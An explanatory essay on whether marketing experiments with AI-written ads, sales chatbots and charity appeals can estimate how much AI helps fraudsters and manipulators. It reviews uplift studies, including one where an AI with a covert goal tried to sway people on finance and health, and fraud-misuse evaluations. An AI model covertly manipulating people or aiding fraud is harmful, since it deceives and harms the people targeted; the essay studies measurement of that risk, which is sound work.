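# Can harmless marketing experiments measure how much AI helps criminals and manipulators?

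## What is malicious uplift, and why look to marketing for an estimate?

Malicious uplift is the extra success that an AI system gives to someone with a harmful aim, such as fraud, covert manipulation or phishing (sending messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). Governments and AI developers want to measure it because decisions about releasing and restricting AI models depend partly on its size. Researchers can seldom measure it directly. But companies and charities routinely run randomised tests of advertisements, donation appeals and sales messages, and some of these tests now compare AI-written messages with human-written ones. The results seem to indicate how much the same systems would help criminals.

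Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that an AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, has taken this kind of result as a sign that scams will become more effective. Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that highly persuasive AI would help scammers overcome a long-standing constraint, the limited supply of human workers.

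The experiment tested charitable giving, though, not scams. Volunteers in a paid online study chatted for about ten minutes and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to a well-known charity. The conclusion about scams follows only if four conditions hold. The experiment must have measured the AI's effect correctly, giving to the charity must resemble paying a fraudster in the respects that matter, and the volunteers must respond roughly as a fraudster's targets would. Finally, spam filters, banks and anything else between the message and the money must not cancel the gain.

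### Uplift, lift and baselines

Uplift is the difference between what a person or group can achieve with an AI system and what they could achieve without it. Usage varies, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several contradictory senses. The research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) has tied the term to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out. OpenAI, when it uses the word at all, has meant the change in a model's own performance from one version to the next. The broad definition given first is the most useful, with "malicious" added where the aim is harmful. Uplift in this sense is not always a gain. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (2026), which draws on interviews with 16 researchers who run uplift trials, Paskov, Wei and colleagues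 call "human uplift" a misnomer because some trials find no improvement.

Marketers measure something narrower called lift, the relative difference in response between two versions of a message. They measure it with an A/B test, which shows different versions to randomly chosen groups and compares the responses. The response is usually a conversion, meaning the action the sender wants, such as a purchase, a donation or, in fraud, a payment. The baseline is whatever the AI version is compared with, which could be a generic message, a message from a human expert or no message at all.

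A larger relative difference, or lift, can come with a smaller absolute difference. Suppose a human-written email persuades 10 of every 10,000 recipients to buy something, and an AI-written one persuades 15. The lift is 50%, but only 5 more people in 10,000 buy. If the human-written email instead persuades 2,000 and the AI-written one 2,100, the lift is only 5%, but 100 more people buy. Estimating how many more people will lose money to fraud requires the absolute difference, which can't be calculated from the lift without the starting rate.

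The charity result needs the same care, because "more than three times" compares increases over a control group rather than total donations. People in the control group chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic. Compared with that group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence. If the control group gave 30 pence on average (an illustrative figure), the totals would be 51.3 pence and 36.6 pence per person, a ratio of 1.4.

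Uplift trials and A/B tests also randomise different people. An uplift trial gives AI to some users, withholds it from others, and compares what the two groups achieve. An A/B test randomises which message each member of the audience receives. The audience's response is evidence of uplift to the sender only if the quality of the message was what held the sender back.

Methodologists judge how far to trust such a result by three kinds of validity. Internal validity is whether a study correctly measures cause and effect among the people it studied. Random assignment is the main safeguard, although it can fail if members of the control group also use AI. External validity is whether the result holds for other people, settings, treatments or outcomes. Construct validity is whether the study measures what the researcher wants to know about. A donation, for instance, might reveal generosity but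 very little about vulnerability to fraud. Paskov and colleagues point out that economists have largely stopped using the term "construct validity". This is a problem for anyone who uses marketing data to study crime, because a huge and careful A/B test can have excellent internal validity and still measure the wrong thing.

### Why direct measurement is scarce

The obvious experiment would randomly assign fraudsters to work with or without AI and compare how much money they took, but research ethics rules it out. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested a Google model on 10,101 people and say that inducing real harm in human experiments is indefensible. They used small stakes instead, and acknowledge that an online study in which nobody comes to real harm does not closely resemble the situations that worry people.

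Researchers also cannot recruit real attackers, so they rely on students, professionals or subject experts, whose motives and constraints differ systematically from those of criminals. This is a problem for assessing worst-case misuse by an attacker, which was the aim of seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees.

Criminals do not publish their conversion rates. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute report a lack of systematic evidence on how AI might facilitate fraud. Offenders try to avoid detection, and incident reports rarely specify which AI model the offender used or how existing defences performed. Some researchers study criminals directly. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes an automated system that poses as a victim and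 converses with scammers who make the first contact. This helps researchers learn scammers' tactics, but it cannot show how many real people would have paid.

AI developers run some of their own uplift trials and withhold much of the detail, often for safety reasons. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that developers' reports leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week for the task. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) tabulates nine public evaluations of language models on harmful tasks. Four gave no sample size, two of the others put ten people or fewer in each condition, and only one of the nine released its data. Eight dealt with biological, chemical or similar threats, one with hacking, and none with fraud.

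Persuasion researchers also keep some data private. Hackenburg and colleagues withheld most of their transcripts, partly because they contain personal data and partly because transcripts labelled with how much each conversation changed someone's views could help to train a persuasion model.

### The case for marketing evidence

The argument for turning to marketing starts from the fact that a salesperson and a fraudster both have to catch a stranger's attention, win some trust, and get the stranger to give something up. Mai and colleagues, drawing on UK fraud law and an analysis of incidents, divide a fraud into six stages. In one, the fraudster makes contact, builds rapport, and deceives the target into sharing information or transferring assets. If "deceives" were changed to "persuades", this could describe a sales conversation. The other five stages are planning, gathering intelligence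 on targets, faking identities or documents, evading detection, and scaling up. We can learn little about most of those from sales tests, so the resemblance holds for only part of the crime.

Marketing experiments can also be very large, which matters a lot when few people respond. Of the two emails, one converts 10 recipients in 10,000 and the other converts 15. A trial with 110 people, the median size of the uplift studies in the sample that Paskov and colleagues describe, would most likely record no conversions. (Those studies measured performance on tasks, where effects can be much easier to see.) A firm that sends 500,000 emails of each version should expect about 500 conversions from one and 750 from the other, a difference it would almost certainly detect.

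Marketing tests also measure what people do, such as clicking, buying and giving, whereas surveys record what people say they think or would do. This matters because, according to earlier work that Hackenburg and colleagues cite, AI's effects on attitudes can be uncorrelated with its effects on behaviour. Academic versions of these tests involve tiny sums, however. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), an experiment that compared AI-written donation appeals with human ones, participants decided how much of a ten-cent bonus to give away.

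Finally, advertisers and charities already run these tests, with messages they would have sent anyway, so a researcher who uses the results exposes nobody to a new risk and does not have to recruit anyone.

Marketing data is plentiful and convenient, but applying it to scams requires assuming that AI gives a dishonest sender whatever advantage it gives an honest one. A weak form of this premise, that AI helps both at least a little, might support a general warning like the Cloud Security Alliance's. An estimate of malicious uplift needs a stronger form, in which the gain is the same size for both. That size can be measured as a percentage lift or as extra conversions per thousand messages, and if fraud and sales start from different conversion rates, the gains cannot match on both measures.

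### Does a benign result carry over?

Vaccaro and colleagues write that insights from benign tasks "do not readily generalize to malicious contexts", and they give three reasons. Malicious work has adversarial aims and concealed methods, while benign tasks have open criteria for success. Malicious users exploit a system's weaknesses instead of staying within the limits its designers set, as ordinary users do. Finally, research on benign tasks reports the average improvement for typical users, but safety depends on the most that a determined bad actor could gain.

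The difference between worst case and average is probably the most serious problem with using marketing data here. An A/B test measures a whole audience's average response to one message, but a fraud ring may need only a method that works very well on a few hundred people. Concealment also matters, because people reading an advertisement generally know that someone is selling something, while fraud depends on the victim not knowing what is going on. The point about exploiting systems is harder to apply because it fits hacking better than persuasive email, although a scammer does have to get the email past a filter.

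Vaccaro and colleagues make these arguments in a position paper, though, and did not test the same AI on a benign and a malicious version of one task. The benign research they had in mind includes clinical decision support and collaborative writing, which are further from fraud than a sales pitch is. They also favour safe substitutes for harmful tasks, provided researchers first show that performance on the substitute predicts performance on the harmful task. Their claim is therefore compatible with some marketing results carrying over, but it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to generalise.

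Some experimental evidence supports their caution. Akbulut and colleagues used the same basic design in finance, public policy and health. Participants either talked with an AI that had a covert goal or read static information cards. Results in one domain did not reliably predict results in the others. The AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, though this may partly be because the health cards were unusually persuasive on their own. Even so, if results do not generalize reliably across three tasks that one team built to a common plan, it would be rash to assume that they generalize from a charity appeal to a romance scam.

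People also disagree about whether marketing persuades anyone very much. The question came up in a 2021 forum discussion of an essay on the risks of persuasive AI, whose author saw no clear examples of easy and scalable ways to influence people. One commenter objected that direct-response marketing, which includes spam mail and online sales advertisements, has a robust record of getting people to buy things. A sceptic replied that rigorous studies find the effects of advertising to be tiny. The first commenter answered that those studies concern brand advertising, whereas in direct-response marketing the effects of A/B testing are "immediately clear and apparent". The sceptic then cited a 2017 study by Johnson and colleagues, which followed 2.2 billion Google ads through to outcomes such as purchases and sign-ups and, in the sceptic's reading, still found small effects. The sceptic asked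 three times for opposing evidence, but the first commenter named no study and appealed only to a long history of tests with measurable effects on revenue.

The sceptic had better evidence, but the two commenters were partly arguing about different baselines. Studies of whether advertising works compare people who see an advertisement with people who don't, while a direct-response marketer's A/B test usually compares one advertisement with another. Both commenters could be right, because an email may persuade very few people and a rewritten version may still persuade 50% more, as with the 10 and 15 buyers in 10,000.

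Fraudsters already send messages, so measuring what AI adds to their success requires comparing versions of a message. The comparison with no message is still needed to show how large the effects are in absolute terms. A 50% lift on a rate close to zero produces few extra victims per message, and the total harm then depends heavily on how many messages criminals can send. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that, in mass persuasion, the number of people a message reaches tends to vary far more than how persuasive it is to each of them.

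## What have experiments with AI-written advertisements, appeals and sales messages found?

AI-made advertisements have mostly performed about as well as human-made ones, sometimes slightly better or worse. The largest gains in sales and donations have come from AI systems that hold a conversation, such as a shop's chatbot or the fundraising AI that beat the canvassers. There are exceptions, several of which depend on what the AI was compared with.

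Most of the advertising experiments measure the click-through rate, the share of people shown a message who click on it. In the tests of image advertisements below, the rates range from about 0.15% to 4.4%, so a large relative increase may amount to one extra click per thousand people.

### Advertising images

The largest comparison uses data from Taboola, a company that places advertisements on news sites such as MSN and NBC News. In July 2023, Taboola gave its advertisers a free tool that generates images and captions. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) analyses clicks on Taboola's advertisements. It focuses on images because advertisers can easily reword a generated caption but need skill and software to alter a generated image.

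Advertisers often run several versions of an advertisement side by side to see which does best. The researchers compared sibling advertisements, which one advertiser created on the same day for the same product and campaign, some with AI images and some with human-made ones. Because advertisers tend to leave successful advertisements up for longer, the researchers stopped counting clicks for a whole set of siblings as soon as one stopped running. The final sample contained 4,633 advertisements from 202 advertisers, shown about 370 million times.

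Across all campaigns combined, the AI images had a click-through rate of 0.76% and the human-made images 0.65%, a lift of about 17%. But some campaigns attract more clicks than others whatever image they use. If those campaigns showed more AI images, the combined difference would partly reflect the appeal of their products rather than the use of AI.

When the researchers compared AI images only with their siblings, the advantage disappeared. The AI images drew an estimated 7% fewer clicks, or 4% fewer after adjustments for things like the caption's wording and the cost of the advertising space, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. The uncertainty around the first estimate runs from about 19% fewer clicks to 6% more, so a true gain of 17% is unlikely. However, this was not a randomised experiment, and Taboola's software influenced who saw which sibling.

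The average effect may combine gains for some AI images with losses for others. Exner and colleagues asked five people to judge whether each picture was AI-generated. Their estimates imply that AI images that looked definitely human-made drew about a third more clicks than human-made images that looked equally human, while the most artificial-looking AI images drew about a fifth fewer than comparable human-made images. The researchers conclude that AI images do better if they don't look like AI. That may be right, but they did not randomise how artificial the pictures looked, and a picture that looks fake may also be worse in ways that the adjustments for colour, sharpness and other features did not capture.

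The tool also used Stable Diffusion 2, an image generator now several generations old. *AI in disguise*, a later set of slides by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues on the same data, reports that images from newer models still vary in how artificial they look. The slides do not show how many people would click on those images.

An experiment with banner advertisements on Google's network found a gain about as large as the one that disappeared from the Taboola data. Hyesoo Lee and Anindya Ghose of New York University, with two colleagues from Emory University, compared banners by human experts, the same banners after editing by AI, and banners that AI made from scratch. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* reports that the wholly AI-made banners raised click-through rates by up to 19%, while the edited ones brought no significant improvement. The researchers' explanation is that an AI editing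 someone else's design can't freely arrange the whole picture, and viewers found the edited banners less realistic.

Dataïads' *AI Advertising Effectiveness 2025*, a blog post by a company that sells AI advertising software, gives the underlying figures. The banners were for cosmetics and beauty brands, and the click-through rate rose from 3.73% to 4.44%, or about seven extra clicks per thousand showings. The test had 105,999 showings and 4,026 clicks across ten conditions. With roughly 400 clicks per condition, the data can support a gain but not a precise estimate of its size.

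The same team found that advertisements labelled as AI-made had a 31.5% lower click-through rate. The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent* explains that the comparison is with unlabelled human advertisements, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of adding a label to an AI advertisement. Going by Dataïads' figures, labelled AI advertisements had a rate of 2.56%, about 42% below the 4.44% for unlabelled, wholly AI-made banners. This comparison is rough because some of the labelled advertisements were human designs that AI had edited.

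Labels may matter less for written arguments, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. A fraudster would leave the label off anyway, so the unlabelled comparison is the relevant one for measuring how much AI helps criminals and manipulators.

An Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company produced a much larger lift. *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence to Create Visual Content in Digital Advertising*, by Remi Daviet and Yohei Nishimura, describes the method, which combined an image generator with one model that predicted which images people would click on and another that predicted which would suit the brand. The system learned from field tests as it ran, so it could search a very large number of possible images without the expense of testing them all.

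INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) reports that an AI system's images averaged a click-through rate of 0.98%, about 50% higher than the 0.65% for a professional designer's. A second AI system, which optimised images only for their looks, reached 0.78%. The first system therefore led the designer by 0.33 percentage points and the other AI by 0.20. Much of the gain seems to have come from learning which pictures people click on, and a human designer with the same click data might have improved too.

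Eighteen months later the researchers tested the system again without retraining it. Its images averaged 3.38%, and the company's current human-designed campaign averaged 3.24%. The AI was still ahead, but its lift had fallen from about 50% to 4%, and the absolute gap had more than halved. INFORMS presents the second test as confirmation that the system's advantage lasts. That test took place in a busy booking season against a different human campaign, so the AI's images may have become less effective, or the human campaign may have been better.

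*Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) reports the experiment most like an uplift trial. It compared advertisements by people who worked with an AI with advertisements by people who worked with another person. The researchers ran both sets on the social media platform X for 20 days, where they were shown 4.9 million times and received 7,546 clicks. The click-through rates were almost identical, although an AI that rated the advertisements beforehand had predicted more clicks for the ones people made with AI. This mismatch is a reason to be cautious about replacing field tests with AI judges.

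### Video and personalised messages

Human-made advertisements clearly did better in one test. Ipsos' *AI Ads Are Good Enough — And That's the Problem* (2026) reports that the market research company and Syracuse University tested 20 video advertisements for 10 major brands on 3,000 US consumers. Half were the brands' own commercials. Syracuse University's *Newhouse Research Finds AI Ads Fall Short on Sales Impact* (2026) adds that these all dated from before 2021, so nobody had used AI to make them.

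The researchers made the AI versions by having Google's Gemini watch each commercial and work out a brief that could have produced it. Gemini then turned the brief into a list of shots, and OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 produced the advertisement. People chose among several attempts but did not edit the result. The human-made commercials scored 14% higher on an index of short-term sales impact and 17% higher on an index of long-term benefit to the brand.

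These indices come from viewers' responses. Ipsos has checked its measures against sales in other campaigns but did not measure sales in this one. The comparison was also demanding, because major brands had paid professionals to make the commercials, while the AI versions were shown without the editing a competent marketer would give them. Syracuse University described the gap as surprisingly slim. Viewers noticing that the advertisements were AI-made probably explains little of it, because only 25% of the people who saw one were even somewhat confident that AI had made it.

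AI video did much better when a company used it to address customers individually. *Can Generative AI Create Low-Cost Personalized Video Ads That Engage Consumers?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) describes a randomised experiment that Madhav Kumar and Anuj Kapoor ran with 21,328 existing customers of an Indian retailer of eco-friendly products. One group received a WhatsApp video in which a digital copy of the brand's ambassador greeted each customer by name and suggested products based on past purchases. A second group got a personalised image with text, and a third got a generic video.

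The personalised videos raised the click-through rate by 9.4 percentage points over the images and by 6.5 points over the generic videos. This absolute effect is far bigger than any found in the image tests. The relative lift is unknown because the research brief leaves out the starting rates. Zaino's *AI-Generated Video Ads Are Getting Personal. Are Consumers Buying It?*, a later article from the same MIT group, gives the gains as percentages instead. If 10% of customers clicked on the generic video, a rise of 6.5 points would take the rate to 16.5%, but a rise of 6.5% would take it only to 10.65%. Percentage points are more likely to be correct, since the brief uses them throughout.

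The retailer's marketing team controlled the words in these messages, and the AI only turned them into thousands of individual videos. The experiment therefore shows the value of a personal video over an impersonal one. No group received personal videos recorded by a human, because of the cost. By the researchers' back-of-the-envelope estimate, 100,000 personalised videos would cost $220,000 with AI and $12 million if a celebrity recorded them. An A/B test compares the effects of individual messages, so it doesn't measure the gain from being able to afford a kind of message that nobody could send before. The novelty may also wear off, which the experiment could not test because each customer received only one message.

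Personalised text had no such success on the platforms of Meta, Facebook's parent company. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues used three language models to write advertisements for a newspaper article and ran them there in the UK, with separate campaigns for women, men, people aged 18 to 24 and people over 55. Each campaign compared a picture with no text, a picture with AI text for a general audience, and three versions with AI text adapted to the group. One of these copied the group's supposed way of speaking, another used themes associated with the group, and the third highlighted the parts of the article most likely to interest it.

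About 12,700 people saw one of the versions, and the researchers counted any interaction, such as a like or a share, as engagement. None of the three kinds of personalisation had a significant overall effect. Older people engaged less with the text that copied their supposed way of speaking (14%) than with the general text (19%). The experiment had no human-written version, so it did not test whether AI writes better advertisements than people do. The results do suggest that wording mattered little in this setting. Among women, 26% engaged with the picture without text and 21% with the general text.

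Personalisation worked on WhatsApp and not on Meta, perhaps because the retailer knew its customers' names and what they had bought, while the Meta campaigns used only someone's age or sex. The two tests also differed in other ways, including the medium, and Meta's delivery system affected who saw each advertisement. A fraudster with a stolen customer database is in roughly the retailer's position, unlike one who sends the same text message to a million numbers.

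AI text does somewhat better in surveys. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) asked participants to choose between AI and human advertisements. They chose the AI advertisements about as often as the human ones when the text was tailored to personality, and more often when it relied on general principles of persuasion. But such choices may not predict behaviour well. El Fraihi and colleagues also surveyed 800 people about their Meta advertisements, and for men, women and young adults, the version preferred in the survey did no better than the others when it ran.

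### Sales in online retail

Clicks are worth little to a shop unless they lead to purchases. In the Taboola campaigns that aimed at purchases, Exner and colleagues found no significant difference between AI-made and human-made images in the share of clicks that led to a conversion. Much better data on purchases come from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which reports seven randomised experiments at one of the world's largest cross-border shopping platforms. The platform added AI to seven parts of its business between September 2023 and June 2024, and compared each with its previous practice. The experiments ranged from tens of thousands to tens of millions of users or products, and five had detailed sales data.

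The largest effect was a 16.3% rise in sales from a chatbot that answered shoppers' questions before they bought. Using AI to interpret search queries or write product descriptions raised sales by roughly 2–3%. In advertising, the smallest effects were undetectable.

The baselines explain much of the order. Shoppers without the chatbot had no live help before buying, so the 16.3% measures the value of having any assistant. A good human assistant might have achieved as much or more. The search experiment compared the AI with a system that already used machine learning, and in most of the other experiments the AI replaced human work. One technical team built everything for one company, so differences in competence or in the market are less likely to explain the spread than they would be across separate studies.

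AI raised click-through rates where the researchers could measure them, and it raised the conversion rate, here the share of shoppers who bought something, by 1% to 22%. The average value of a purchase hardly changed, so the extra sales came from AI persuading or helping more people to buy. Returns did not increase and customer ratings did not fall, so there is no sign that shoppers regretted the extra purchases. Newer and less active customers responded most.

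Fang and colleagues could not tell how much of the gain came from persuasion. A search engine that understands a query in Portuguese helps a shopper find the right product, but a fraudster gains nothing from giving that kind of help. The chatbot and the product descriptions may have worked partly by making the goods sound more attractive, which a fraudster could use, but the experiments do not separate this effect from the value of better information. The 16.3% is therefore an upper limit on what persuasion contributed to the chatbot's sales, unless the informative part of its answers put customers off.

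### Fundraising conversations

The charity experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues has a much tougher baseline than the retail chatbot experiment. It compared AI with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, instructed to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. The 2,888 participants did not know whether they were chatting with a person or an AI.

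The AI's lead over the canvassers, 14.7 pence of the £1 bonus, is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The "more than 3x" ratio is much less precise because it divides by the canvassers' own effect of 6.6 pence, which could plausibly have been as small as 1.5 pence or as large as 11.6.

Compared with the canvassers, the AI raised the share of people who gave something by 6 percentage points, and those who gave donated an average of 12.9 pence more each. In online retail, by contrast, the gain came almost entirely from additional buyers. The small sums involved may explain some of the difference, because a participant can raise a donation from 40 to 60 pence almost without noticing, particularly with money the researchers have just given them. AppcoUK's real donors to Save the Children had given an average of about £36.

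The researchers could not detect a lasting effect. They contacted the participants again about four and a half months later, gave them another £1 and asked how much they would donate. People who had talked with the AI gave 1.4 pence more than people who had talked with a canvasser, with a confidence interval from 2.2 pence less to 5.0 pence more. Neither group differed detectably from the control group. This is disappointing for a charity that wants regular donors, but it offers only limited reassurance about fraud, because a fraudster who has already received a payment may not care what the victim thinks four months later.

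### Why the results differ so much

The table lists the main comparisons. "Showings" counts each time an advertisement appeared to someone, so one person may account for several.

| Study | AI version | Baseline | Sample | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exner and colleagues | AI images | Human-made siblings | 4,633 ads, 370 million showings | Clicks | 0.76% v 0.65% pooled; no significant difference between siblings |
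| NYU Stern | Banners made wholly by AI | Banners by human experts | 105,999 showings across all conditions | Clicks | Up to 19% more; no significant gain for AI-edited banners |
| INFORMS, first test | Images selected with click predictions | A professional designer | One Instagram campaign | Clicks | 0.98% v 0.65% |
| INFORMS, 18 months later | Same system, not retrained | The company's current campaign | One follow-up campaign | Clicks | 3.38% v 3.24% |
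| *Collaborating with AI Agents* | Ads by people working with AI | Ads by people working together | 4.9 million showings | Clicks | Almost no difference |
| Ipsos | Unedited AI video | Major brands' commercials | 20 ads, 3,000 people | Indices that predict sales and brand strength | Human ads 14% and 17% stronger |
| MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy | Personalised AI video | Personalised image; generic video | 21,328 customers | Clicks | 9.4 and 6.5 percentage points more |
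| El Fraihi and colleagues | Personalised AI text | General AI text; no text | About 12,700 people | Likes, shares and similar | No significant overall gain |
| Fang and colleagues, chatbot | AI answers to shoppers | No live help | Large randomised trial | Sales | 16.3% more |
| Fang and colleagues, search and descriptions | AI query interpretation and product text | The platform's earlier practice | Large randomised trials | Sales | Roughly 2–3% more |
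| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI conversation | Professional canvassers | 2,888 people | Donation from a £1 bonus | 14.7 pence more |

A better persuader would plausibly gain more from a conversation than from a banner advertisement. An advertisement shows a picture and a few words to someone who is usually trying to do something else, and professionals have had decades to learn what works in that format. A conversation is longer, and the persuader can answer the other person's objections.

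Hackenburg and colleagues' earlier experiments on political opinions suggest that an AI uses extra room to make more factual claims. The AI wrote 294 words per message with almost no delay, while champion debaters wrote 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead of 4.1 percentage points over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. The unrestricted AI had made about 37 checkable factual claims in each conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. If the AI's advantage lies in how much it can say, it would lose that advantage on a banner with room for eight words.

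But nobody repeated that restriction in the donation experiment, and the AI may have raised more money there for reasons that have little to do with volume. Hackenburg and colleagues cite previous research in which conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to take political action, even though such conversations are good at changing opinions. The donors rated the AI above the canvassers on every quality the researchers asked about, including empathy, so their answers do not identify the cause.

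The audiences also differ. Nearly everyone who sees a banner ignores it, whereas participants in the charity experiment had agreed to a paid conversation and typically stayed for ten minutes. Some of the gap between advertisements and conversations may come from this difference in attention, and a stranger sending unsolicited messages would first have to get people to engage. The retail chatbot worked on ordinary shoppers, but they had chosen to visit the shop, and the chatbot was not compared with a human seller. So among these studies, only one experiment, which involved small sums, supports the claim that AI is much better than skilled people at asking for money by text.

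Estimates of malicious uplift can depend more on which experiment is used than on how good any one experiment is. Someone who compares a mass phishing email to a banner ad would expect AI to increase the number of people who click by somewhere between zero and a fifth. In a romance scam, a fraudster courts the victim through weeks of messages, and someone who compares this to a long fundraising chat might expect AI to triple the persuader's effect. Both comparisons are loose, because a phishing email contains more text than a banner and a ten-minute chat with a volunteer is much shorter than weeks of courtship.

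## How far can the published marketing results be trusted?

Many published marketing gains may be inaccurate, and an inaccurate marketing result can't be used to measure how much AI helps criminals. Advertising platforms don't show each version of an advertisement to similar groups of people. Companies and researchers also tend to report whichever version did best, and disappointing tests often stay unpublished.

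### Divergent delivery

An A/B test is supposed to choose at random who sees which version, but the tests that Meta and Google offer advertisers do so only in part. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) explains the problem using the example of a landscaper who wants to know whether to sell native-plant gardens as beautiful or as good for the environment.

The landscaper chooses an audience, such as wealthy homeowners near Houston, and uploads two advertisements. The platform randomly splits the audience in two and makes each half eligible for one of the advertisements. So far, this is a proper experiment. But the landscaper can't afford to reach everyone, so the platform chooses which people in each half see the advertisement. It fills each space on a person's screen through an automatic auction, which favours advertisements the platform predicts that person will respond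 to. The platform may therefore show the environmental advertisement mostly to people who comment on nature photographs, and the other mostly to people who post about crafts and decor. The two groups then differ in their interests as well as in what they saw, which researchers call divergent delivery. The landscaper sees only totals, broken down at most by traits like age and gender, and can't tell how much of any difference in response comes from the advertisements and how much from the people who saw them.

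An advertising platform can make the worse of two advertisements look more effective by showing them to different types of user. Braun and Schwartz imagine two types, "Poets" and "Quants". Ad A has a larger effect than ad B on both, but Quants respond more to either advertisement, and the platform shows B mostly to Quants.

| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on Poets | 12 points | 8 points |
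| Effect on Quants | 31 points | 29 points |
| Quants as a share of the people shown the ad | 42% | 74% |
| Effect that the test reports | 20 points | 24 points |

The result for A is 58% of 12 plus 42% of 31, or about 20. The result for B is 26% of 8 plus 74% of 29, or about 24. If the platform had shown both advertisements to the same mix of people, A would have won by between 2 and 4 points. Braun and Schwartz argue that such reversals are more likely in a test than in an ordinary campaign, where the platform can stop showing the weaker advertisement. During a test, the platform has to keep showing that advertisement, so it looks for the people most likely to respond.

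They ran into the problem themselves in 2018, when they tested 14 advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, most of them for jobs with the City of Detroit. Women made up 52.2% of the people who saw the advertisements for domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4% of those who saw the ones for patrol officers, which had a man in the foreground. This difference is small, but gender is one of the few characteristics that Facebook reports to advertisers. Its algorithm uses many others, so the audiences may also have differed in ways that the test couldn't detect. The Detroit test also withheld each advertisement from some of the people the algorithm had picked to see it. This gives a sound estimate of each advertisement's effect on its own audience, but the advertisements still can't be compared with each other, because their audiences differ.

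Meta does not dispute that this happens. In *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025) examined 181,890 of Meta's A/B tests. They compared the audiences for the different versions on 86 characteristics, including the 72 numbers Meta's advertising system uses to summarise a user. In 22% of these comparisons, the groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference. In 3,204 tests that compared an advertisement with no advertisement, only 0.16% of comparisons exceeded that threshold.

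Many of the A/B tests compared campaigns with different budgets or intended audiences, so the 22% overstates the problem for a researcher who changes only the advertisement. When both versions had the same goal, audience, budget and bidding, the figure was 14% for campaigns aimed at conversions and 5% for those aimed only at being seen. Burtch and colleagues detected no imbalance under still stricter settings, but only three of the 181,890 tests met them, along with 17 older tests the team found later. Three of the five researchers are Meta employees who own its stock, and a fourth works there part-time. The researchers point out that divergent delivery is deliberate and useful to advertisers, who want to know how an advertisement will perform with the platform's targeting switched on.

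Some researchers now design around the problem. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), an experiment on the comments below social media posts, gave each version an equal budget, launched all of them at once, and tried to show each person only one advertisement. It also spent enough to reach nearly everyone in the chosen area, so the algorithm had little choice about whom to reach.

Few published studies have taken such care. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 published studies that used these tools and found that most wrongly presented themselves as randomised experiments. In the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025), Braun and Schwartz say they object to this presentation, not to the use of the tests.

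Divergent delivery could have affected the experiments that ran AI-made advertisements on advertising platforms. These include the Instagram campaign, the advertisements on X, the personalised text on Meta and the banners by the New York University and Emory team, which ran on a Google network that places advertisements by context, according to The Decoder. It could also have affected the Taboola comparison, which Exner and colleagues call "quasi-experimental". It could not have affected the WhatsApp videos, the shopping chatbot or the charity conversations, because the experimenters, not an advertising algorithm, decided who got which version. The Ipsos test, which showed commercials to survey participants, was not exposed to it either.

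Divergent delivery can't explain the largest gains in sales and donations, because those came from experiments that weren't exposed to it. It makes the results of the platform tests less certain but doesn't predictably inflate them, because the algorithm might find the more responsive audience for either version.

Whether mixing the effects of content and targeting matters for estimating misuse depends on how the criminal reaches people. A fraudster who buys advertisements on Facebook also gets the platform's targeting, so the combined effect is roughly the relevant one. For a fraudster who emails a stolen list of addresses, only the effect of the content matters.

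### The winner's curse

Suppose a company tests 20 AI-written versions of an advertisement against its current one, and all of them are really just as effective as the current one. The measured lifts will still differ from zero by chance. If each side of a comparison gets about 800 clicks, the standard error, which is the typical size of these chance differences, is roughly 5 percentage points. The measured lifts then follow a bell curve centred on zero. The highest of 20 random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors above the centre, so the version with the highest measured lift will on average appear to have a lift of about 9% (1.87 × 5), although its true lift is zero.

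There is also a 40% chance that at least one of the 20 will count as a statistically significant improvement by the usual standard. Both figures apply when each version has its own comparison group. If all 20 share one group of the same size, chance variation in that group affects every comparison, and the winner's average false lift falls to between 6% and 7%. Four times as many clicks would halve the standard error and reduce the 9% false lift to about 5%.

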